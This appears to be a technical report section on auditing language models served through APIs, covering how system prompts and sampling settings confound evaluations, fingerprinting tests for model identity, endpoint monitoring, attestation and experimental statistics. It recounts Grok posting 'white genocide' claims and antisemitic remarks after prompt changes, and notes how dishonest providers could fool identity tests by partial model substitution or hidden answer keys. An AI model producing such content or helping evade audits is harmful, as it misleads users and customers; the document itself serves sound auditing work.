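Google's rules vary within the Gemini family. The *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends keeping temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. But the software developer Schmalbach, citing Google's migration guide, reports in a blog post that Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore all three settings. The AI vendor EvoLink notes that developers get no error or warning. Google Cloud's *Get started with Gemini 3* uses Gemini 3.6 Flash in its examples but still lists a temperature range of 0 to 2 for Gemini 3.

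Evaluators can test whether the temperature setting works by asking an open question many times at temperature 0 and many times at the default. If the answers vary equally, the setting probably has no effect.

With fixed sampling, an auditor who compares two endpoints for the same new Claude model no longer has to worry that one uses a lower temperature, as long as both really serve that model. But fixed sampling makes comparisons with older results harder. Auditors can't repeat a temperature-0 audit from 2024 on the new models, and they can't rerun a retired model at the new default.

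Evaluators are also losing control over reasoning. By default, Claude Opus 4.8 answers without reasoning, while Opus 5 reasons at high effort. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model reasons at medium effort by default, and developers can't turn reasoning off. An evaluator who changes only the model's name in code that omits the reasoning settings therefore also changes how much the model reasons. Matching effort levels doesn't fully solve this, because Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level.

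### The same model in an app and through an API

Consumer apps have wrappers that API users don't get. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps in its release notes and says they don't apply to the API. The prompts give the model the current date and long guidance on tone, formatting and sensitive subjects. An evaluator who uses the API without a system prompt is therefore not testing what people see in the app. Pasting the published prompt into an API request brings the test closer to the app, but it doesn't add the app's search tools, stored memories or filters.

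One company can also run several wrappers around the same model. Since May 2025, xAI has published prompts for Grok on GitHub, with separate files for its chat app and for @grok, the account that answers posts on the social network X.

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after a prompt change caused a scandal. On 14 May 2025, @grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the account's prompt without authorisation early that morning, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic.

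A second case, in July 2025, comes closer to an experiment. @grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI apologised a few days later. It attributed the posts to an update to the code around the model. The update had been live for 16 hours, and xAI described it as independent of the underlying language model. To find the cause, xAI's engineers removed parts of the instructions and watched what changed. They blamed a few lines, including a statement that @grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

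xAI could run that test because it had the weights, the old instructions and the new ones. Someone outside the company who compared @grok's posts from one day to the next would have seen an extreme change and could easily have concluded that xAI had retrained the model. Someone testing Grok through the API would have sent none of those lines and might have seen no change at all. The explanation is xAI's own, and outsiders had no way to confirm that the weights had stayed the same.

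Published prompts help researchers reconstruct such events, but they describe what a company intends to run, so an unauthorised change like the one in May would not appear in them.

### Watching one endpoint over time

Evaluators who can't see a wrapper can still watch for changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends an endpoint the same prompts every few hours. Each round uses 800 short requests. The monitor keeps only the first token of each response and converts it into a list of numbers, with similar tokens getting similar lists.

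It then compares the new responses, Y, with a baseline set, X, by *energy distance*:

E = 2 × average distance between X and Y − average distance within X − average distance within Y

Suppose 0 represents the token "Yes" and 1 represents "No". At first the endpoint always starts with "Yes", and later it starts with each word half the time. The average distance is 0.5 between old and new outputs, 0 among the old outputs, and 0.5 among the new ones. The energy distance is twice the first average minus the other two, or 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. If nothing had changed, it would be zero apart from sampling noise.

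A permutation test turns each distance into a p-value. Reporting a change whenever the p-value is below 5% would cause a false alarm about once in 20 checks, or more than once a day with hourly checks. The monitor instead adds up evidence over successive rounds and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold. It then uses the latest responses as the new baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tested the monitor on models they hosted themselves. They changed the model family, the version, the software that runs the model, the precision of the weights and the temperature, one at a time. The monitor detected the first four changes in the next round. It took 18 rounds, or about 18 hours, to detect the temperature change, from 0.7 to 0.6. The monitor raised no false alarms in these tests.

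All five changes produced the same kind of alert, so an alert alone can't show whether the model or the wrapper changed. Leshin and colleagues list system prompts among the possible causes of instability, but they didn't change one in any of their five tests. Because the monitor reads only first tokens, it could miss a system prompt that affects only the later part of an answer.

Recording the billed input token count with every round would help narrow down why answers changed. If the answers change just as the count rises by 79 tokens, the provider has probably added a prompt, though it could have switched to a new model with a different tokenizer. If the answers change but the count doesn't, the cause could be new weights, different sampling, other hardware, unbilled text or a rewritten prompt of the same length.

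Some endpoints change so often that there is no stable baseline. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several providers of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. Nearly every round triggered an alert at DeepInfra, but none did at the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer. Frequent alerts could mean that a provider constantly updates its endpoint or that it spreads requests over different kinds of hardware.

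In December 2025, the monitor reported a change at another provider, Parasail. The company confirmed that one of its machines had failed and that it had moved to a different hardware supplier, which the responses alone could not have shown.

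## Identification tests built to tolerate wrappers

An auditor can avoid many false positives by measuring something that differs more between models than between wrappers. The name a model gives when asked is a poor choice because training and system prompts can both change it. SOLAR-10.7B, an open-weight model, gave its name as GPT-3 when Pasquini and colleagues asked, a common result of training on another company's outputs. Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues found in *TRAP* (2024) that GPT-4 Turbo gave the correct name until a system prompt identified it as Claude.

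An answer that a model gives every time can still change with the wrapper. When Gubri and colleagues asked Llama-2-13B-chat for a random string of four digits, it always answered 4529 under its default system prompt. It always answered 8273 under a marketing prompt and 2341 under a Shakespeare prompt.

### Training on many wrappers

LLMmap, the test that Pasquini and colleagues built, sends an application eight fixed questions and uses a classifier to work out which of 42 model versions wrote the replies. They wanted questions that met two criteria. Let y(q; m, w) be the answer that model m in wrapper w gives to question q, and let d measure how much two answers differ. The best question for telling models apart is

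q* = argmax_q E_{m,m′} [ d( y(q; m), y(q; m′) ) ]

and the most stable question for a given model is

q* = argmin_q E_{w,w′} [ d( y(q; m, w), y(q; m, w′) ) ]

The first formula averages over pairs of models and the second over pairs of wrappers around one model. The answer to "What is 2 + 2?" is very stable, but the question is useless because nearly every model answers 4. "What's your name?" separates models, but a persona changes the answer. "Who created you?" worked better because system prompts affected the answer less.

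The researchers used the formulas only as a guide. They collected about 50 promising questions, some written by hand and some by ChatGPT, and searched for the combination that identified models best. Requests that models refuse were useful because each model has its own way of refusing and keeps to it under most system prompts. Ethical questions with an expected answer, such as "Is racism wrong?", and sentences that mix languages were also useful.

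LLMmap uses a classifier to identify a model's version from its answers to up to eight questions. The classifier was trained on answers from each model in 75 wrappers. Each wrapper combined one of 60 system prompts with a temperature between 0 and 1 and a repetition penalty, and a fifth of the wrappers also simulated retrieval or told the model to reason step by step. The test wrappers reused none of the system prompts or templates from training. LLMmap identified the right version 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% with three.

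That average is better evidence about system prompts and sampling than about retrieval. If LLMmap were always right in the four fifths of wrappers without retrieval or step-by-step reasoning, it could be right only 77% of the time in the other fifth and still average 95.3%. The simulated retrieval also used random passages, which Mazuryk and colleagues found can affect answers much less than related passages do.

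LLMmap's accuracy was lowest for Llama-3-70B, at about 85%, mainly because the classifier confused it with models fine-tuned from it. Accuracy also fell to 81% for models the researchers left out of training and added later by storing a sample of their answers. When an application deliberately replaced replies that named a developer or contained a standard refusal, accuracy fell by more than half, although asking other questions could restore most of it.

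A classifier trained on many wrappers may still fail on a kind that was absent from its training data. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) asked nine models LLMmap's questions in the middle of long conversations and compared their answers with those from new conversations. The comparison wrongly flagged the genuine model in 35% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, partly because the answers referred back to the conversation.

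### Asking for answers that can be counted

Parikh's one-word questions need no trained classifier. For each of 94 models, Parikh asked up to 96 questions eight times each and counted the answers. To identify an endpoint, the method adds up how well each model's counts predict the endpoint's answers:

score(m) = Σ ln [ (n_m(c, a) + 0.1) / (N_m(c) + 0.1 V_c) ]

The sum covers every question c and the answer a that the endpoint gave to it. n_m(c, a) is how often model m gave that answer, N_m(c) is how often Parikh asked model m the question, and V_c is the number of distinct answers to c across all models, plus one. The model with the highest score is the match.

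Suppose that when asked eight times to name a smell, model A answered "petrichor" six times and "lavender" twice, while model B answered "lavender" all eight times, and V_c is 11. If the endpoint answers "petrichor", the fraction is 6.1/9.1, or 0.67, for A and 0.1/9.1, or 0.011, for B, which favours A by 61 to 1. "Lavender" would favour B by only about 4 to 1. Unusual answers therefore affect the result most, and the added 0.1 stops a single odd answer from ruling a model out.

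With one answer per question, Parikh's method identified the exact model 54.5% of the time from 10 questions, 92.5% from 40 and 98.4% from all 96. Guessing would be right 1.1% of the time. In a blind test on ten models served by another host, the method identified all ten.

Parikh then gave 14 of the models a system prompt and compared their answers with profiles built without one:

| | 10 questions, asked twice | 20, asked twice | 31, asked twice | 31, asked four times |
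|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 66% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 60% | 82% | 89% | 94% |
| "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." | 56% | 74% | 86% | 91% |

The prompts reduced performance by 6 to 16 percentage points, but asking more questions recovered much of the loss. Unlike in an equality test, more data usually helps here, because the method only identifies the nearest known model.

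In the earlier colour example, model A's answers with its role prompt have an average log probability of −1.260 under bare model A and −1.275 under bare model B, so a likelihood score with accurate profiles would choose A given enough answers. It would need about 95 to be right 95% of the time, because the role prompt's effect is large compared with the difference between the models. Squared distance would wrongly choose B, since the answers are 0.140 from A and 0.135 from B. The choice of score also made a large difference in Parikh's data, where 40 answers to a common set of questions identified the model 92% of the time by likelihood and 65% by a distance between answer distributions.

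If an endpoint serves a model that Parikh never profiled, the method wrongly returns its closest relative among the profiled models. Parikh made all the profiles at temperature 1 with each model's default reasoning setting. Because the questions are public, a dishonest provider could send them to the genuine model or put an answer key in a hidden prompt. Parikh suggests keeping a secret set of questions, but has not tested this.

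Long conversations can change short answers too. Tian found that Gemma-3-27B, asked for a random digit, chose 3 in 94% of fresh conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones. A test based on random numbers then flagged the genuine Gemma every time.

### Comparing which tool a model picks

Many commercial models now act through software tools, such as a calendar or an email service. In AgentProv, Wang and colleagues offer a model several tools that do the same job and record which one it calls. For the request "Schedule a team sync for Thursday at 2pm," the tools are create_event, schedule_meeting, add_event and book_calendar_event, all with identical descriptions. The test shuffles their order each time so that a habit of picking the first one doesn't skew the results.

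The auditor collects 50 choices in each of 20 such situations from both the endpoint and a trusted reference. The test then computes

T = Σₖ Σₐ (rₖ(a) − sₖ(a))²

where rₖ(a) is the share of all the reference's responses in which it chose tool a in situation k, and sₖ(a) is the same share for the endpoint. Answering without a tool and making a malformed call each count as a choice. A permutation test then gives the p-value. The statistic is the same squared distance as in the colour example, so any extra tolerance comes from measuring tool choices instead of text.

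AgentProv is based on the idea that a customer-service prompt changes how a model writes but has little effect on whether it prefers create_event to add_event. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models and never judged a model to be different from itself. Model Equality Testing and the rank-based uniformity test also distinguished all 630 pairs, so AgentProv's advantage is in avoiding false positives. In the hidden-prompt experiment's 15 comparisons, AgentProv made one error, an adapted version of LLMmap made three, the rank-based uniformity test made 8, and Model Equality Testing made 10.

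AgentProv's one error came from Gemma-3-1B, whose tool calls changed format under the customer-service prompt. With only 15 comparisons, AgentProv's true error rate could be as high as about 32%, even if the comparisons were independent, which they aren't. AgentProv also rejected two of six unchanged models under a system prompt that set rules for calling tools, but none under a safety policy. Companies that sell AI agents are likely to use prompts that set such rules for tools.

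The test is fairly hard to fool by imitation. Describing the genuine model's tool preferences in the substitute's system prompt moved the substitute further from the genuine model. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on a larger one's choices passed in the situations used for training but not in new ones.

A dishonest reseller is harder to catch if it substitutes a smaller model for only some requests. AgentProv detected GPT-4o-mini standing in for GPT-4o when it answered 60% of requests, but not when it answered half. AgentProv failed to detect GPT-5.4-mini in place of GPT-5.4 even at 60%. A reseller could therefore use the smaller model for half of its requests and pass. The test rejected one of two 4-bit copies, while the two older tests rejected both.

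### Allowing for the wrapper in the null hypothesis

The older tests compare an endpoint with one reference configuration. A *composite null hypothesis* allows a set C of wrappers that count as honest. It holds that the endpoint runs the claimed model m in at least one of them:

H₀: p(y | x; endpoint) = p(y | x; m, w) for some w in C

Gao and colleagues had used a very small C, containing only full and half precision. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) proposes a null hypothesis that covers trivial changes to the question, such as adding or removing the dots in a name.

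Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, apply the idea to commercial endpoints, to detect providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. They reason that a wrapper shifts all the answers together, whereas partial substitution leaves most answers unchanged and makes a few improbable. Their test adjusts for the common shift and then counts the improbable answers.

The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model's weights. This copy reads each of the endpoint's answers and computes the *surprisal* of every token, which is the negative logarithm of the token's probability. At temperature T, token t has surprisal sₜ(T). If the token had come from the model itself at that temperature, its expected surprisal would be Hₜ(T), with variance σₜ²(T). The score of an answer is

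z(T) = Σₜ (sₜ(T) − Hₜ(T)) / √(Σₜ σₜ²(T))

A typical answer from the claimed model scores near 0, and a score above 3 should be rare. Suppose a ten-token answer from the earlier three-token vocabulary (token scores 2, 1 and 0) contains the top token four times and the bottom token six times. That answer scores 3.8 at T = 1 but only 2.1 at T = 2, so an auditor who assumed T = 1 when the model ran at T = 2 would flag an ordinary answer.

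To avoid this, API-TAIL picks the one temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up as closely as possible to zero. It then counts K, the number of answers that still score above 3, and compares K with a threshold:

τ = max over w in C of q₀.₉₅(K | w)

For each wrapper in C, the auditor simulates many honest audits with the local copy and finds the value that K exceeds in at most 5% of them. The threshold τ is the highest of these values. C contained 16 to 19 wrappers, which differed in temperature, truncation, penalties, default system prompt and weight precision.

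Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, with 200 requests per audit. For the results below, they simulated a provider that sent 10% of requests to an earlier Qwen release or to a cheaper Gemma model:

| | Highest false-alarm rate | Power of API-TAIL | Power of Model Equality Testing | Power of rank test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, up to 30 tokens | 3.5% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
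| Qwen, up to 400 tokens | 0.2% | 69% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma, up to 30 tokens | 0.3% | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma, up to 400 tokens | 6.9% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

The two older tests used the same wrappers and threshold rule. This stopped their false positives but left them unable to detect the substitution.

The arithmetic of mixtures probably explains much of this. If a provider replaces only a share ρ of its answers, every difference in probability is ρ times what a complete swap would produce, and the squared distance that MMD measures is ρ² times as large. At 10%, that is a hundredth. In the colour example, sending one request in ten to model B gives a squared distance of 0.00005, compared with 0.14 for the role prompt, so any threshold high enough to pass the role prompt would miss the substitution. API-TAIL counts individual improbable answers, so its signal shrinks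 only in proportion to ρ. At 10%, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, and on short Qwen answers the test needs eight improbable ones to raise an alarm.

Mei and colleagues adapted the older tests themselves and were promoting a competing test. They also tested substitution rates only up to 25%, so the zeros don't show that the older tests would miss a complete swap.

The low false-alarm rates apply to endpoints with fairly ordinary wrappers. All 26 used the requested temperature, and none had documentation that mentioned an added system prompt. One other endpoint's documentation does mention such a prompt, and API-TAIL flagged that endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. This happened even though C included a default system prompt, so the test's tolerance for one system prompt evidently doesn't extend to all others.

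Some substitutions also went almost undetected. When the earlier Qwen release came from its developer's own platform, API-TAIL detected it at most 7% of the time on long answers, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted.

### What tolerance costs

Because API-TAIL's threshold is a maximum over C, adding a wrapper to C can raise it but never lower it. A single wrapper can raise it enough to greatly reduce the test's power. When Mei and colleagues fitted the temperature by ordinary maximum likelihood instead, a wrapper that combined two penalties raised the threshold for long Qwen answers from 5 to 10, and the test's power fell from 69% to about 6%.

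But leaving wrappers out of C causes false alarms. When C omitted the penalty settings, API-TAIL flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers.

In the extreme case, an allowed wrapper makes the claimed model answer just like the substitute, as happened when Parikh turned reasoning off for Kimi K2.5. If an auditor accepts that setting as legitimate, the one-word questions cannot detect a provider that serves the older Kimi K2 instead.

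Lower precision is a more common example. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies. Classifiers of this kind can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but these were only 48% to 52% accurate, no better than guessing. API-TAIL includes lower-precision copies in C, so it accepts them by design. In Parikh's audit, 18 endpoints that matched the claimed model still differed detectably from other providers' endpoints for the same model, and the method can't determine whether those differences matter to customers.

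Tian compared a tolerant score and a strict one in LINEUP, a test that sends the conversation so far to the official model several times and ranks the endpoint's reply among the official ones. With the tolerant score, which came from a classifier, LINEUP rejected 5% to 7% of replies when nothing had changed and 0% to 14% when the endpoint used a different temperature, truncation setting, system prompt or 8-bit weights. With the strict score, which was the reply's likelihood under the claimed model, LINEUP rejected a temperature change every time. Customers whose contract specifies the exact configuration need the strict score, but the tolerant one is the right choice for those who only want to know which model is answering.

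Using the same conversation on both sides also means the test doesn't have to tolerate the conversation's effects, which matter because a model that takes over a conversation tends to imitate the style of the earlier replies. A classifier detected DeepSeek V4.1 Flash presented as Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 97% of DeepSeek's own conversations, but in 72% when Sonnet had written the first four replies. LINEUP detected 81% of such substitutions from four replies, across six pairs of models, with a false-positive rate of 5.6%. The auditor needs access to the official model and must use the endpoint's sampling and reasoning settings.

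### What only attestation could establish

All these tests identify the model from its answers. Two systems with the same output distribution will pass or fail them equally often, whatever weights they run, so no output test can prove that an endpoint runs a particular set of weights. Hardware attestation could come much closer, because it checks the computer that produces the answers.

It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the chip signs a statement containing a measurement of the software inside, a short code that changes if the software does. The statement also includes a random number the customer just sent, so the provider can't reuse an old statement, and a key that ties the statement to the current connection.

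The software then has to identify the model. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a design in which the program that runs the model is open source, so anyone can check what it does. The program computes a digest of the weights as it loads them and adds this to the signed evidence, while the weights stay secret.

For an open-weight model, a customer can compute the expected digest from the published files. A secret model has no published files to check against, but Cai and colleagues point out that the digest can still show that a name always refers to the same weights. That would show whether a change in behaviour over time came from the model or the wrapper. If the digest stays the same and the answers change by more than sampling noise, the wrapper must have changed.

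Attesting the weights alone leaves the system prompt, retrieved documents and sampling settings unverified. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a broader attestation, which certifies that specific weights produced an output from specific inputs under a specific system prompt. Even this proves only what ran, so a hidden prompt can be correctly attested and still be harmful.

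This protection appears to slow the model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one GPU with and without it. With the protection, the first token took 9% to 16% longer to arrive. Total output fell by 15% with a single request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at once. The larger obstacle is that providers have to adopt it, and a reseller that swaps models has no reason to volunteer. Customers must also trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

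Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need to trust the manufacturer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes that a provider publish a commitment to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule, then attach a proof to each answer that anyone can check without seeing the committed information. Producing one proof took 450 seconds on a graphics processor for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. With the default settings, a provider could also skip just under half of the computation and still pass the check. For large commercial models, hardware attestation is therefore the only one of these methods that could now practically establish which weights produced an answer.

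## How to separate the model's effect from the wrapper's

To find out how much of a score is due to a model's weights, evaluators have to vary the model and the wrapper separately, even if they can prove which weights produced each answer. They first need to decide which difference between models they want to measure.

### Choosing a target

Let s(m, w) be the average score of model m in wrapper w on a set of prompts. A researcher who studies what training changed usually wants the bare model's score, s(m, w₀), and can measure it by sending every model the same prompts in w₀. Other researchers can easily repeat this test, but few customers use a model this way. Some services also add text even when the evaluator sends no system prompt.

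A regulator is more likely to want an average, because one model may run inside thousands of products. The target is then

s(m) = Σ_w π(w) s(m, w)

where π(w) is the weight given to wrapper w and the weights sum to 1. The evaluator runs every model in every wrapper on the list and publishes both the list and the weights, since either can change the result.

A company choosing a model for its chatbot needs s(m, w*), where w* is the chatbot's wrapper. It runs each candidate inside a copy of the product, with the same document index, tools and filters, on prompts like those its customers send. The result may not hold for other products.

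These targets can favour different models. Suppose model A behaves safely in 90% of bare runs and 70% of runs with a role prompt, while model B does so in 80% and 78%:

| | Bare | Role prompt | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Model B | 80% | 78% | 79% |
| A's lead, in points | 10 | −8 | 1 |

The researcher would call A safer, and a company that uses the role prompt would call B safer. The regulator's answer depends on the share of use that is bare. If that share is π, A's average lead is 10π − 8(1 − π) points, which is positive only when π is above 44%.

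None of these people would learn much from comparing A under the role prompt with B bare. B would lead by 10 points, but if the wrappers were swapped, A would lead by 12. Published comparisons are often like this because each laboratory tests its own model in its own setup.

### Running every model in every wrapper

A *crossed design* runs every model in every wrapper, on the same prompts, with repeats. It lets the evaluator write the score of model m in wrapper w on prompt p as a sum:

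score = μ + αₘ + β_w + (αβ)ₘ_w + γₚ + ε

μ is the overall mean, αₘ is the model's effect averaged over the wrappers, and β_w is the wrapper's effect averaged over the models. The interaction, (αβ)ₘ_w, is the average for a model-wrapper pair minus those three terms. γₚ is the prompt's effect, and ε is noise, including any tendency of a prompt to suit one model more than another.

In the example, the overall mean is 79.5%. Model A's effect is +0.5 points and B's is −0.5. The bare wrapper adds 5.5 points and the role prompt subtracts 5.5. Adding these terms gives 85.5% for A with the bare wrapper, but A scores 90%, so the interaction is +4.5 points. It is −4.5 for A under the role prompt, and the signs are reversed for B. The interaction is nine times as large as the model effect, so "A is 1 point safer" poorly describes the difference between the models under either wrapper.

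Comparing the two models in the same wrapper cancels the overall mean, the wrapper's effect and the prompts' effects. This leaves the difference in model effects, 1 point, plus the difference in interactions, which is 9 points when the models run bare and −9 under the role prompt. These add up to the observed leads of 10 and −8. If each model has run in only one wrapper, and the two wrappers differ, no number of runs can separate these terms.

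The change in A's lead between the two wrappers, 10 − (−8) = 18 points, is a convenient measure of the interaction. Gringras reports the same statistic for sycophancy, where a scaffold moved the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 by 35.6 points.

Trhlik and colleagues used a crossed design in their country experiment, which let them separate shifts shared by all the models from differences between models. On matters of taste, changing the framing moved the gap between Northern and Southern countries by an average of 1.9 rank positions. All five models moved in the same direction between the neutral framing and the vlog, so this shift is mostly a wrapper effect. The models also differed in which side they favoured, with Mistral, Qwen and Claude favouring Southern countries. On factual questions, changing the framing moved the gap by only 0.4 positions.

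Adding up percentages works badly near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room to move. Suppose a role prompt lowers one model's score from 90% to 80% and another's from 50% to 31%. The second model loses almost twice as many percentage points, but both models' odds fall by a factor of about 2.25, from 9 to 4 for the first and from 1 to 0.44 for the second. Whether there is an interaction therefore depends on the scale. A reversal like the one between A and B, however, appears on any scale that keeps scores in order.

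Statisticians usually handle such data with a *generalized linear mixed model*, which adds up the effects on the log-odds scale and treats the prompts as a sample from a larger pool. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend these models for benchmarks in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), because they split the variation in scores into its sources and estimate how hard each question is. NIST illustrated the method with 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. An evaluator can add terms for wrappers and interactions to such a model.

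### How many runs a comparison needs

For two models with true success rates p₁ and p₂, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the number of independent runs per model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 82.5% and 77.5%, this is 7.84 × 0.319 / 0.0025, or about 1,000 runs per model. Detecting the 10-point gap between A and B without the wrapper takes only about 200.

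Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting a gap between two models, because an estimate of how the gap changes combines the noise of four averages instead of two. To detect a 5-point change in the gap when scores are near 80%, an evaluator needs about 2,000 runs for each of the four combinations of model and wrapper, or 8,000 in total. Detecting the 18-point change in the example would take only about 150 runs for each. A small study can detect a reversal this large, but if it finds no interaction, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

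Many published scores come from far fewer runs. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

ISED's comparison relies on whether intervals overlap, which is a rough guide. If two models score 80% and 84% on 1,000 independent runs each, their 95% intervals are about 77.5–82.5% and 81.7–86.3%. These overlap, yet the difference is significant at the 5% level. An interval for the difference itself avoids mistaking overlap for the lack of a significant difference.

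Repeating a prompt adds less information than adding a new one. A model may handle some prompts safely almost every time and fail on others almost every time, so the second answer to a prompt is partly predictable from the first. With P prompts and R repeats of each, the effective number of independent runs is

PR / (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation in single results that comes from differences between prompts. If ρ is 0.5, running 100 prompts ten times each gives 1,000 results that are worth about 182 independent runs. Even with endless repeats, the total could never exceed 200.

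Giving both models the same prompts recovers part of the loss, because a prompt that is difficult for both has little effect on the difference between their scores. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the two models' success rates on individual prompts have a correlation of 0.8. With ten repeats, detecting a 5-point gap near 80% takes about 550 prompts per model if the models get different prompts, but only about 150 if they share them. With one run per prompt, about 600 shared prompts are enough, which reduces the total from 1,500 runs per model to 600. An evaluator with plenty of prompts should therefore usually run new prompts rather than repeat old ones. Repeats are still needed to measure how much a model's answers to one prompt vary, or how often a rare failure occurs.

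The same reasoning applies to wrappers when the target is an average over many products. If A's lead over B varies across wrappers with a standard deviation of 9 points, a study with two randomly chosen wrappers estimates the average lead with a standard error of at least 6.4 points. More runs in the same two wrappers can't reduce the error below 6.4 points, but using twenty wrappers would reduce it to about 2. A's 1-point average lead in the example therefore applies to those two wrappers and is almost no evidence about wrappers in general.

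### Comparing a model with itself

An evaluator can measure the setup's effect by comparing a model with itself. Running model A twice in the same wrapper shows how much its score varies by chance, including any numerical noise on the server. The evaluator can then run A in two different wrappers to see how much the wrapper changes its score. In the example, changing the wrapper shifts A's score by 20 points and B's by 2. Both models need this test, since an evaluator who tested only B would have missed the large effect on A.

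If the evaluator tests model A on Monday and model B on Tuesday, a change the provider makes overnight looks like a difference between the models. Mixing the calls to A and B in random order spreads the effect of such changes over both. In a long study, running the same-wrapper control at the start and again at the end can reveal changes that happened in between.

These controls also help an auditor interpret a score gap when the endpoint's wrapper is hidden. If an endpoint scores 15 points below the reference model, and plausible wrappers change the reference model's score by up to 3 points, at least 12 points of the gap must come from something else, provided the auditor's list of wrappers is complete. Calibrating a statistical test over a composite null hypothesis makes the same allowance formally.

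To find out which part of a wrapper changes the results, evaluators can switch the parts on and off. A system prompt, retrieval and a higher temperature, each on or off, make eight combinations. For the same total number of runs, testing all eight gives more information than testing the three parts separately, because each part is present in half of all the runs and absent from the other half. It also shows whether one part changes the effect of another, which adding them one at a time to a bare model would not. Including a condition with irrelevant retrieved passages helps to separate the effect of their content from that of a longer prompt.

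### Showing that two models are close enough

A customer who asks whether two endpoints are the same usually needs to know only whether any difference between their output distributions is small enough to ignore. An ordinary significance test can't show this, whatever the sample size.

In an *equivalence test*, the evaluator first sets a margin, the largest difference between the models that would not matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large, rather than zero as in a standard test. The evaluator declares the models equivalent only if the data reject this hypothesis, which requires the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between minus and plus the margin. A 90% interval gives a 5% error rate because the evaluator is running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one at each end of that range.

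Suppose two models score 80% and 81% in 1,000 independent runs each. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.9 to 3.9 points. The models are equivalent at a margin of 5 points, but at a margin of 3 the result is inconclusive.

With 20,000 runs each and the same scores, the interval narrows to roughly 0.3 to 1.7 points. An ordinary test would then show that the models differ, and the equivalence test would show that they are equivalent at a margin of 3 points. Both results are correct, but the second is more useful to the customer. With the equivalence test, larger samples help the evaluator reach the right conclusion instead of making tiny wrapper effects count against the provider.

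Narrower margins require many more runs. If two models have the same true rate near 80%, an 80% chance of showing they are equivalent requires about 1,100 runs per model at a margin of 5 points, 3,000 at 3 points and 27,000 at 1 point. Liu and Gandy's kernel tests extend equivalence testing from single scores to whole output distributions, though it's harder to say how far apart two distributions must be for a customer to notice.

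The evaluator should base the margin on the decision at stake and fix it before seeing any results. It should not be set at the largest difference found between wrappers, even if customers already tolerate a difference that large. In the example, this would give a margin of 20 points, wide enough to call A and B equivalent in either wrapper, although B fails twice as often as A when bare.

### Controlling the grader

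In many evaluations, another language model grades the answers. That grader has its own wrapper, which includes a system prompt, a temperature and often a scoring guide. If two laboratories use different graders, or one laboratory changes the grader's prompt between tests, a difference in scores may come entirely from the grading.

Graders that compare two answers can be sensitive to which comes first. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had models judge pairs of answers in both orders. On 1,120 pairs, swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts 76.2% of the time for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. They also calculated an instability score for each question:

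IPI = number of pairs with inconsistent verdicts / number of pairs

With six answers to a question there are 15 pairs, so five inconsistent ones give a score of 0.33.

Suppose a grader judges 75% of pairs consistently, dividing them evenly between two equally good models, and picks whichever answer is shown first in the other 25%. A model whose answers are always shown first will win 62.5% of the time. Showing every pair in both orders removes this advantage.

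Graders were much less reliable when the answers were similar in quality. Feng and colleagues tested them on an easier set, with answers from six models of varying ability, and a harder set, with all six answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash. Graders were about three times as inconsistent on the harder set, and even the best, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Newer graders may do better. But evaluators need to compare one model in two wrappers as a control, and these comparisons often resemble the harder set, so graders are likely to be least reliable on them.

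Having the judge write its own rubric for each question before comparing answers reduced the instability score by 16.1%, and panels of judges improved performance by up to 15%. More reasoning helped only slightly. Human judges were also inconsistent, with an instability score of 0.332 on the complex tasks.

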